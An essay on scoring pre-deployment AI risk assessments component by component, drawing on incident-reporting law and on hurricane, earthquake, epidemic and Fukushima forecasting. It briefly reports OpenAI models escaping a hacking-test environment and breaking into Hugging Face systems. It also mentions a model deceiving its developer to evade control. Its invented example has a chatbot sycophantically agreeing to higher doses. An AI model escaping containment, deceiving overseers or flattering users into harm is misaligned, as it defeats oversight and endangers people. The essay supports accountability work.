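# Finding which part of a pre-deployment AI risk assessment was wrong

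## What a risk assessment predicts and what the public can check

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and write down what harm a model might do, how likely that harm is, and why they consider the release acceptable. Such a risk assessment is a forecast. Some released models go on to do harm that their assessments did not lead people to expect. To fix the assessment, the developer needs to know which part of the forecast was wrong. A developer that overlooked a kind of failure has to search more widely next time, whereas one that listed the failure but underestimated its frequency has to measure it better. It also matters whether the published evidence is good enough to show which part was wrong.

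### The five components of a risk forecast

Much of modern risk analysis starts from a definition that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published in 1981. To describe a risk, in their account, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each possible scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

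R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …}

Keeping the set matters because multiplying each probability by its consequence and adding up the results gives a single figure for expected harm, which can be the same for a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster.

For an AI model, it helps to split the scenario into hazard type and context and to add change over time, which gives five components. The *hazard type* is the kind of thing that can go wrong, such as an agent (a model that acts on a computer on its own) deleting data. The *context* is who uses the model, for what, with what access and under which safeguards. *Probability* is how often the hazard leads to a harmful event in a given context, per use or per period. *Severity* is how much harm an event does. *Trajectory* is how the risk changes within a long conversation, after launch as use spreads, or from one model generation to the next.

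In an invented example, a company releases a chatbot that advises people on medicine doses. It expects adults to ask about common painkillers for themselves. It predicts that 10 in every million answers will lead someone to take too much, that the usual result will be a day of nausea, and that the rate will hold steady. The table shows what happens if the company gets one component wrong and the other four right.

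| Wrong component | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard type | The doses are correct, but the chatbot recommends two medicines that are dangerous together. Nobody had listed interactions. | Search more widely for hazards; add tests for interactions |
| Context | Parents ask about infants. For adults, every figure holds. | Test parents' questions, or block them until the chatbot passes |
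| Probability | The users and the harm are as expected, but 50 answers per million lead to an overdose. | Measure again on a larger, more realistic sample; check answers more strictly |
| Severity | Overdoses are as rare as predicted, but they damage people's livers. | Re-estimate the harm per event; restrict advice on the most dangerous medicines |
| Trajectory | Early answers match the forecast, but the rate climbs in long conversations as the chatbot starts agreeing with users who want a higher dose. | Test long conversations; track the rate by conversation length |

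In real cases, different errors can produce the same total. Suppose the company predicted 10 overdoses per million answers and counts 50. It may have misjudged the rate for adults. Or the adult rate may be exactly 10, while a tenth of all answers go to parents of infants and lead to 410 overdoses per million, for an overall rate of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 410 = 50. Infants then account for 41 of every 50 overdoses, and stricter checks on adult doses would barely help. To tell which error it made, the company has to break the count down by user.

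A single poisoning is even weaker evidence about the rate. At 3 million answers a month, the company's own forecast implies 30 overdoses a month, so one well-publicised case doesn't contradict it. The same case would be strong evidence against an assessment that didn't list overdoses as a hazard. One event can also show that a severity ceiling was set too low. To show that a probability was wrong, an outsider usually needs to know how many incidents there were and out of how many uses.

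Engineers have long made forecasts in this form. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, describe a method that came to prominence in the Apollo space programme and that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor core. The method does not transfer neatly to AI, because engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators and breakers, but a neural network cannot be divided into components with their own failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, over exact probabilities. They also object that AI assessments often leave their assumptions undocumented, so nobody can verify how far a safety claim extends. In the dose example, if an assessment assumes that only adults will ask but does not state this, outsiders cannot later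 check that forecast about context.

### Where developers publish their forecasts

The best-known public forecast is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they explain at greater length why they consider the remaining danger acceptable. Both are based on a safety framework, the company's standing policy on which capabilities or levels of risk require it to add safeguards or hold a model back.

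California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model. They can do this in a system card. The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, by one of a few listed routes such as help with a biological weapon. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gives dosing advice and poisons hundreds of people one at a time.

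The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* touches on all five components. Companies that sign must identify risks and write scenarios for them, explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. Finally, they must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, which comes close to naming the evidence that would prove them wrong.

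This gives outsiders limited information. The estimates are allowed to be qualitative, such as "moderate". The full report goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Two weaknesses bear directly on checking forecasts. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified,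 and overlooking such risks leads to errors of hazard type. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because a threshold depended on a word like "severe" with no measurable condition. These scores cover written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

### Where outcomes come to light

When a model causes harm, the fullest account of the cause often comes from the developer's own post-mortem, because the developer has the logs. But the developer also chooses what to include. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits.

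Independent collections cover more incidents in less detail. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scrapes news headlines worldwide, as *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes. These collections are good evidence on hazard types, because a well-documented entry shows that something can happen. *RiskLens* (2026) uses them this way in a tool that compares a planned product with past incidents and recommends the ones its assessors should consider. The collections are weaker evidence on severity, because a monitor that depends on headlines will pick up serious harms and miss minor ones. The average recorded case will therefore look worse than the average real one.

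They are weakest on probability. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that incident databases cannot measure risk without knowing how widely people use the systems in question and what share of incidents anyone reports. In the simplest case:

true rate = reported incidents ÷ (number of uses × share of incidents reported)

Suppose the dose chatbot gives 40 million answers in a year and people report 40 overdoses to a database, or one per million answers. The database doesn't show what share of overdoses people report. If they report one in ten, the true rate is 10 per million, exactly as the company forecast. If they report one in fifty, the true rate is 50 per million, five times the forecast.

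Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, categorise and analyse incidents differently, which makes incidents hard to compare. A rising count could mean that incidents are becoming more common, that the definition has widened or that people are reporting them more diligently.

### What the law requires after an incident

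Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, and the Code of Practice has the most demanding rules on reporting causes. A developer that has signed the Code must report to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. This first report covers the dates, the victims and the chain of events. The developer must also include a root cause analysis in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. An investigator could often use those facts to tell a context error from a missing hazard. However, the reports go to regulators, and the Code requires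 developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports.

California requires much less. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The statute does not require the developer to report the cause. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although from 2027 a state office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

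New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final form in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act has the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and also leaves out the root cause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, highlights the act's shorter deadline of 72 hours.

All of these duties apply only if an incident counts as serious enough. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got out of the test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and notified EU regulators. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the incident reportable under the AI Act but warn that future ones may not be. GovAI's *Improving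 Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Their answer is understandable, because three of the California statute's four categories of incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade control.

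A European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal EU report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems". The article notes that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

GovAI, an AI policy research group, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, requiring independent investigations of the serious ones, and specifying which data developers must preserve. Near misses would be especially useful for checking probabilities because they are more common than disasters and do not involve deaths. But more reporting duties will not necessarily lead to more reports. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and that no standards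 yet exist for analysing an AI incident afterwards.

### Whether developers check their old forecasts

Outside AI, IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, already stresses the importance of comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones (clause 6.4.3), according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The EU Code has similar requirements. Signatories must investigate the causes of serious incidents to inform their risk assessments, and must update a model's report when an incident or near miss materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risk. Their safety margins must also allow for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which a developer can hardly do without having scored its earlier assessments.

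There is little sign that this happens routinely. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how developers could systematically link data on use and harm to their earlier risk analyses, and they describe current monitoring as largely voluntary and fragmented. They do mention field studies of how models affect users, whose results have shaped developers' safety protocols. But a company can add a safeguard after an incident without finding out which estimate in the old assessment was wrong, and then reuse the method that produced it in the next assessment. The framework grades from Stelling and colleagues also suggest that where a company has set no measurable threshold, there may be no estimate to check.

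### Why "absolute rates remain low" is hard to score

Suppose a system card describes some misbehaviour by a new model and adds that "absolute rates remain low". No later observation could clearly show this to be false, because the sentence gives no figure and does not specify what counts as an instance or whether the rate is per message, per task or per user. If one message in 10,000 contains a failure and conversations run to 50 messages, about one conversation in 200 contains a failure. One failure per 100,000 tasks also sounds low, but at 20 million tasks a day it means 200 failures a day. A reader who later learns of those 200 daily failures cannot say that the forecast was wrong, because the developer may have meant exactly that rate.

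The word "remain" adds a claim about the rate over time, with no end date. It is also unclear whether the rate comes from the company's own tests, its employees' use or the public's use.

Vague wording also leads to bad arguments after a harm occurs. Critics are prone to hindsight bias and will think the harm was easier to foresee than it was, while the developer can reply that the wording never ruled it out. A precise forecast can also become untestable. If the company adds a new filter a week after launch, nobody will learn what the rate would have been without it, so a low count afterwards is weak evidence for or against the original estimate.

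For the dose chatbot, a forecast that people could score might read: "In the first three months, between 5 and 20 of every million answers to adults will lead to an overdose, and fewer than one overdose in a hundred will need hospital treatment. We are 90% confident in each figure." The frequency estimate could be wrong even if the severity estimate is right, and anyone with the data could tell. The range is wide, but 50 overdoses per million would still fall outside it. Scoring rules, the formulas statisticians use to grade probability forecasts, also require numbers. Some developers now produce such numbers for certain kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for instance, replays past conversations with an unreleased model to predict how often the misbehaviour will occur, and the company can compare that prediction with the rate after launch.

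## How weather, earthquake and epidemic forecasts are checked part by part

The best-known scoring rule for probability forecasts dates from 1950, when Glenn Brier published it. A forecaster gives each possible event a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Afterwards the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two over *N* forecasts:

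BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that the rule is "strictly proper", which means forecasters worsen their expected score whenever they state a probability they do not believe.

### Calibration error and resolution

A Brier score on its own doesn't show what the forecaster got wrong. In 1973 Allan Murphy split it into three terms. To calculate them, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Group *k* has nₖ forecasts with probability pₖ, and events followed a share ōₖ of them. The share of events across all the forecasts is ō. Then:

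BS = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ (pₖ − ōₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ (ōₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō (1 − ō)

Calibration error is the gap between what the forecaster predicted and how often events followed. Meteorologists usually call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad. Resolution is high when event rates differ widely between the forecaster's groups, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are, so the forecaster cannot change it.

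Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance on 50 occasions and it occurs on 10 of them, then gives it a 50% chance on another 50 occasions and it occurs on 20. The observed rates are 20% and 40%, and the overall rate is 30%.

- Calibration error: ½ (0.1 − 0.2)² + ½ (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01
- Resolution: ½ (0.2 − 0.3)² + ½ (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01
- Uncertainty: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The score is 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.21. Someone who forecast 30% every time would also score 0.21, with no calibration error and no resolution. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

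The two forecasters have the same score but need different repairs. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes a method for seeing this, which it credits to Siegert. The method replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given, then scores the forecasts again. The forecaster who said 10% and 50% would now say 20% and 40%, and the score would fall to 0.20. That forecaster already knows which situations are riskier and only has to correct the numbers. This recalibration doesn't help the forecaster who always says 30%, who has to learn what distinguishes the risky situations.

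Of the five components of a risk forecast, calibration error relates most directly to probability, and resolution to context. In the earlier dose-chatbot example, answers about infants were far more likely to lead to an overdose. A company that forecast the overall rate of 50 per million for everybody would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution.

Resolution is unsafe to read alone because the differences are squared, so it is just as high when the forecaster has the risky and safe situations the wrong way round. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is always certain and always wrong. Its resolution is the highest possible, and only the calibration term, which is 1, shows the error.

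Small samples are another difficulty. If the true rate in the example had been 10%, chance alone would have produced 10 or more events in 50 tries about one time in 40. If it had been 50%, chance would have produced 20 or fewer about one time in ten. So the example gives decent evidence that the 10% forecasts were too low, but only weak evidence that the 50% forecasts were too high.

### Hurricanes: separate records for track and intensity

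The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind speed every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare the forecasts with the "best track", a history of each storm that they reconstruct once all the data are in. They calculate two errors and never combine them into one grade: the track error, which is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and the intensity error, which is the difference in wind speed.

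Forecasts of where Atlantic hurricanes go have improved much more than forecasts of how strong they get. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that track errors for forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, but it reports only a "modest decrease" in intensity errors. The National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Intensity Forecast Errors* lists yearly average errors of 13.6 to 20.4 knots in the 1990s for forecasts two days ahead. The average for 2020–24 was 10.0 knots, a little over a third below the typical year of the 1990s, but in 2025 the error rose back to 13.7. A score that combined track and intensity would have shown steady progress and hidden that most of it came from better track forecasts.

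A larger error can mean that the forecasters did worse or that the storms were harder to predict. To separate these, NHC compares its errors with those of a simple baseline model, which uses only past storm behaviour and the current storm's recent motion or strength:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The figures below are for Atlantic forecasts two days ahead.

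| | Track, 2020–24 | Track, 2025 | Intensity, 2020–24 | Intensity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC error | 58.7 nautical miles | 53.4 nautical miles | 10.0 knots | 13.7 knots |
| Baseline error | 203.1 nautical miles | 190.6 nautical miles | 16.5 knots | 23.1 knots |
| Skill | 71.1% | 72.0% | 39.4% | 40.7% |

The National Hurricane Center's intensity error was 37% higher in 2025 than in the previous five years, but its skill relative to the baseline rose slightly, because the storms were harder to predict and the baseline's error rose by 40%. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute missing the 10-knot target for intensity error mainly to an unusually large share of storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots within a day.

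In AI risk terms, a storm's intensity corresponds to severity, and its track is closest to context, since it determines who is exposed. NHC tests probability separately. Its forecasters give each area of disturbed weather a chance of becoming a tropical cyclone, in steps of 10%, and later check how often cyclones formed. In 2025 they issued 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, but when the seven-day forecasts gave a 10–30% chance, cyclones formed more often than forecast.

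Scoring the formation forecasts also catches errors that the track and intensity scores leave out. NHC scores a track or intensity forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time being forecast. An unforeseen storm therefore adds nothing to the track error before it forms. An AI developer that scored its estimates only for the hazards it had listed could similarly miss errors involving hazards it had not listed.

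### The double penalty for an event in the wrong place

Rain falls in many patches at once, which creates a problem that storm-track forecasts don't have. Under the obvious method of checking a rain map square by square, a forecast that puts a shower in slightly the wrong place can score worse than one that misses it entirely. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Suppose 20 mm falls on one square of a 100 km by 100 km map and none falls anywhere else. Forecaster A predicted exactly that shower, but 10 km too far east, and forecaster B predicted no rain at all. A is off by 20 mm in two squares, the one where the rain fell and the one where A predicted it, for a total squared error of 800. B is off by 20 mm only in the square where the rain fell, for a total of 400.

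Wernli, Paulat and colleagues (2008), in *SAL*, proposed scoring three properties of the rain separately:

- Structure (S) compares the size and shape of the rain areas. It is positive if the predicted areas are too broad or too flat, and negative if they are too small or too peaked.
- Amplitude (A) compares the total rain over the whole map. It is the predicted amount minus the observed amount, divided by the average of the two, so it runs from −2 to +2.
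- Location (L) combines two distances, each divided by the longest distance across the map. One is how far the predicted centre of the rain lies from the real centre. The other reflects whether the separate rain areas are as spread out around that centre as they should be. L runs from 0 to 2.

A perfect forecast scores zero on all three. Forecaster A scores zero on structure and amplitude, and about 0.07 on location, because 10 km is about 7% of the map's 141 km diagonal. Forecaster B scores −2 on amplitude, the worst possible underestimate.

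The same problem can arise in risk assessments. A company might expect 30 overdoses a month from questions about painkillers and instead get 30 from questions about sleeping pills. If its staff check the forecast drug by drug, they will record a false alarm for painkillers and a miss for sleeping pills. They may then conclude that the whole estimate was worthless, even though the total was right and the only error was which drug the questions were about.

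### Earthquakes: number, magnitude and location

Seismologists go furthest in testing one forecast several ways. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international testing project, asks modellers to divide a region into small cells and each cell into bands of magnitude. For every resulting bin they state how many earthquakes they expect over, say, five years. In the standard version, the chance of *n* earthquakes in a bin with an expected number λ follows the Poisson distribution:

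P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) ÷ n!

The testers then check the number, magnitudes and locations of earthquakes separately. In the number test, they add up the expected earthquakes in all the bins and compare the total with the number observed. In the magnitude test, as *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes it, they ignore where and when the earthquakes happened and rescale the forecast so that its total matches the observed one, which keeps an error in the number from affecting the result. They then calculate how likely the observed magnitudes were under the forecast, and do the same for many simulated earthquake records generated from the forecast. If the real record is less likely than nearly all of the simulated ones, the forecast fails. The space test works the same way for locations.

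These tests correspond fairly closely to checks of probability, severity and context. They are still standard, and *The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025) uses a software toolkit that includes all of them. But they can only check what a modeller has predicted. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) applied CSEP tests to three models and could run the magnitude test on only one, because the other two did not forecast magnitudes.

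In *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010) checked twelve forecasts for Italy against past earthquakes. For 1998–2002, all twelve passed the magnitude test and four failed the space test. Three of those four had set a tiny background rate for about half the map, and two of these three expected only about one earthquake per 100 million cells there. A magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck one of those cells, off the north coast of Sicily. It was enough to make both forecasts fail, because good predictions elsewhere could not make up for such a low rate in that cell.

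One of the four forecasts predicted more earthquakes than occurred. This widened the range of results that a test of all its components together would accept, so the forecast passed. It failed when Werner and colleagues held the number of earthquakes fixed, which showed that the error in the number had hidden an error in another component.

The same forecast contained a clear severity error. It gave no chance to earthquakes above magnitude 6.25 in one cell in western Sicily, where the 1968 Belice earthquake had a magnitude of 6.39 and killed several hundred people. The forecast still passed the space test for that decade because it allowed for smaller earthquakes in the same cell.

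A forecast can fail a test because of an error that can be fixed without changing the science behind it. Six of the forecasts tended to predict too many earthquakes because they had been calibrated on a different magnitude scale from the one in the rules. A magnitude of 4.95 on that scale is about 4.7 on the official one, so the calibration included earthquakes below the official cut-off of 4.95.

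The result of the number test also depends on the assumed amount of random variation. Between 1907 and 2006, Italy averaged 8.55 qualifying earthquakes per five-year period. Under a Poisson distribution, one of the twenty periods should have fallen outside the 95% range, but four did, partly because earthquakes cluster. One forecast failed the number test in four of five decades under the Poisson assumption, but didn't fail in any when Werner and colleagues allowed for the variation seen in the historical record.

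Passing a test can also be weak evidence that a forecast is good. The twelve forecasts had such similar magnitude distributions that the magnitude test rejected none of them except over the longest periods. Most modellers had also fitted their forecasts to some of the earthquakes used in the tests, so a pass might only show that a model could reproduce data it had been fitted to. For this reason CSEP relies mainly on prospective tests, which *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) defines as tests that use only data gathered after the modellers have submitted their work.

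### The tsunami height assumed at Fukushima Daiichi

The March 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant followed from a severity error of the same kind as the magnitude ceiling in Sicily. The plant's designers had listed tsunamis as a hazard but assumed a maximum height of 3.1 metres, the level recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The wave that flooded the site reached 14–15 metres, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. The flooding knocked out almost all the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

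| Estimate or measurement | Height |
|---|---|
| Tsunami assumed in the original design | 3.1 m |
| Tsunami that the seawalls could withstand | 5.5 m |
| Operator's revised maximum, 2009 | 6.1 m |
| Operator's trial calculation, 2007–2009 | about 15 m |
| Actual wave, March 2011 | 14–15 m |

The estimates were low because they all left out large tsunamis from the stretch of the Japan Trench opposite the plant. The designers relied on historical records, which contained none, and the method behind later official estimates by the operator, TEPCO, assumed that no earthquake there would generate one. In the trial calculation, TEPCO dropped that assumption, placed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast, and got almost exactly the tsunami height that later occurred. TEPCO asked an engineering society to review the method but took no interim precautions, and the regulator did not require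 any.

So a good severity estimate existed by 2009, and the failure was partly in how the company and the regulator used it. A reviewer who compared only the official forecast with the outcome would miss this and recommend better modelling, which the company had already done.

The size of the error also mattered less than whether the estimate was above or below the height of the ground. TEPCO's diagram of the flooding puts the ground around Units 1–4 at 10 metres above the reference sea level. An estimate of 9 metres would have been much closer to the truth than 3.1 metres, but would still have suggested that the main buildings would stay dry. The shaking also exceeded the design assumptions at most of the reactors, but the IAEA found no sign that it caused notable damage to safety equipment. The engineers had built in generous margins for earthquakes, which protected the equipment, but no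 comparable margin for floods.

### Epidemics: when the peak comes and how high it is

Epidemic forecasters have to predict a curve, so their methods are the best guide to checking a predicted trajectory. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run flu forecasting contests since 2013 and scores the timing and height of the seasonal peak separately. *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* covers the first contest, which had 13 forecasts. In the opening round, three came within 1% of the eventual peak level, but only one came within a week of the peak date. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports a similar pattern for 14 models. Their skill was highest for the height of the peak and for short-term forecasts, and generally low for the week of the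 peak and the start of the season.

For week-by-week case numbers, forecasters usually give ranges. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score them. Take a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the true value *y* with probability 1 − α. For a 90% range, α is 0.1. The interval score is the sum of three parts, and lower is better:

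- spread: u − l
- underprediction: (2/α) × (y − u), if the true value is above the range
- overprediction: (2/α) × (l − y), if the true value is below the range

For the dose chatbot, the 90% range was 5 to 20 overdoses per million answers to adults. If the true figure is 10, the score is just the width of the range, 15. If it is 50, underprediction adds a penalty of 20 × 30 = 600, for a total of 615. A competitor's more cautious range of 1 to 100 scores 99 in both cases. A wide range therefore protects against large penalties but scores worse than a narrow range that contains the true figure. A system card that merely calls a rate "low" isn't penalized for being vague.

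The weighted interval score extends this to several ranges at once. Forecasters supply a median *m* and *K* ranges, and the score combines them:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] ÷ (K + ½)

Here ISₖ is the interval score of range *k*. The total still divides into spread, overprediction and underprediction. The median's error counts as overprediction if the median was too high and as underprediction if it was too low. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of US deaths and hospital admissions, used eleven ranges. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the score the de facto standard in the field.

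Bracher and colleagues split each forecast's score into the width of its ranges and a penalty for outcomes outside them, and use this to explain why one flu model did better than another in the 2016–17 season. The two models' ranges were similarly wide, but outcomes fell outside the second model's ranges more often, so it scored 0.35 against the first model's 0.25 (lower is better). Both models were also too cautious, since their 80% ranges contained the outcome 88% and 100% of the time.

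One value in ten should fall outside a good 90% range, so a penalty in a single week doesn't prove a mistake. Only a long run of penalties on the same side indicates a bias. Weekly scores can also mislead when a forecaster predicts the right curve but places it two weeks late. The weeks before the peak then count as underprediction and the weeks after it as overprediction, which is the double penalty again, in time instead of space. Scoring the date and height of the peak directly avoids this.

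The choice of scoring rule also depends on how heavily to penalise a large miss. Under the logarithmic score, which the CDC contests used in a modified form, a forecaster who called an event impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, unless the organisers cap the penalty. Under the weighted interval score, the penalty grows with the distance between forecast and outcome, so a near miss receives only a small one. Bracher and colleagues suggest that a conservative rule such as the logarithmic score may suit settings where one badly wrong forecast has severe consequences. This seems to apply to the most dangerous AI hazards.

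### What carries over to AI

Much of this would work for AI models with little change. A developer can state probability, severity and context separately, record the figures before release, and score each one afterwards. It can also compare its forecasts with a baseline, as NHC does. For a new model, the natural baseline is a forecast that it will misbehave as often as the previous model did. If the developer's own estimate is no more accurate than that, its testing has added nothing to the forecast.

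For common kinds of misbehaviour, the earthquake number test is a better fit than the Brier score. If 50 answers in every million cause harm, a forecaster who always says "zero" has a Brier score of 0.00005, and one who always forecasts the exact rate does better by less than three billionths. The number test instead compares the forecast number of events with the number observed. A forecast of 30 overdoses a month implies, under a Poisson distribution, that about 95% of months will have between 20 and 41, so a month with 60 would be strong evidence against it. But the developer should expect clusters, as in Italy, and use a wider range, because one trick for getting round a safeguard can spread online and cause dozens of incidents in a week.

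Repeated forecasts are harder for AI developers to obtain. Even in 2025, when it made relatively few forecasts, NHC could check 148 two-day Atlantic forecasts, and it had 1,270 from the previous five years. Many concerned the same few storms and so were not fully independent, but there were enough to reveal a bias. An AI developer may have a billion conversations to count but only one forecast about them. Counting the conversations can establish very precisely whether that forecast was right, but checking whether the developer's method tends to give estimates that are too low takes many forecasts across many models and kinds of misbehaviour.

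AI incidents also lack an agreed reference measurement. Hurricane forecasters use the best track, a smoothed reconstruction that they accept even though it can differ by several miles from the storm's actual position. The Italian forecasts show how easily a mismatch in definitions can be mistaken for a factual error. An AI risk forecast can also change the outcome, as when a developer responds by adding a safeguard. Hurricane forecasters do not face this problem, but epidemic forecasters face a milder version of it, because people who hear that a wave is coming may stay at home.

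The most basic difference is that AI risk assessment has no complete set of categories for what can go wrong. Every earthquake within the testing region has a location and a magnitude, so it falls into some bin, and no modeller can leave a place off the map by accident. AI risk assessment also has no agreed way to measure the distance between contexts. A rain forecast can be off by 10 km, but nobody can say how far parents of infants are from adults asking for themselves. When something unexpected happens, an investigator therefore has to decide whether it was a new hazard or an extreme case of a listed one. Even Fukushima can be classed as either, because the tsunami was a listed hazard that was higher than expected, but it was caused by a magnitude 9 earthquake that Japanese scientists had not thought credible off that coast. With AI, investigators will often have to make that judgement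 about a single event, without a long series of forecasts to help them.

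## Dividing one harm among the components

Even with only one serious harm to explain, an AI developer can compare each component of its forecast with what happened. One method measures how unlikely each feature of the event was under the forecast. Another replaces the predicted figures with the observed ones and tracks how the total harm changes. Both require the developer to have written down numbers before release.

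### Measuring surprise

Suppose that before releasing the dose chatbot, the company describes what the next serious harm will look like if there is one. It sees a 90% chance that the cause will be a wrong dose and not some other failure. If so, it sees a 5% chance that the patient will be an infant. For an infant who gets a wrong dose, it sees a 50% chance of a hospital stay. Finally, it sees an 80% chance that such a case will arise in the first few messages of a conversation. Later, the chatbot's second answer gives a parent a wrong dose, and an infant ends up in hospital. The chain rule of probability gives the forecast probability of this combination (the vertical bar means "given"):

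P(hazard) × P(context | hazard) × P(severity | hazard, context) × P(trajectory | all three) = 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.018

The surprise of an outcome with probability *p* is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another. Taking logarithms turns the product of the components' probabilities into a sum, so each component gets its own share of the total surprise.

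| Component | What happened | Forecast probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard type | Wrong dose | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Context | Infant | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| Severity | Hospital stay | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Trajectory | Early in the conversation | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| All four | | 0.018 | 5.80 |

Context makes up three-quarters of the surprise, so the company should first ask why it expected so few cases involving infants. The table describes an event that has already happened, so it leaves out the fifth component, probability. The company has to measure that by counting how often such events happen.

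A large surprise doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, since things with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time. The size of the surprise also depends on how finely the company divides the possibilities. If it had split the 5% equally among the twelve months of an infant's first year, the surprise would have been 3.6 bits higher, although the forecast would have been no worse. A comparison with a baseline avoids this problem. If infants made up 40% of serious cases with the previous model, a forecaster who repeated that figure would have had a surprise of 1.32 bits, three fewer than the company's. Three bits correspond to a factor of eight, so this one case favours the old figure over the company's by eight to one.

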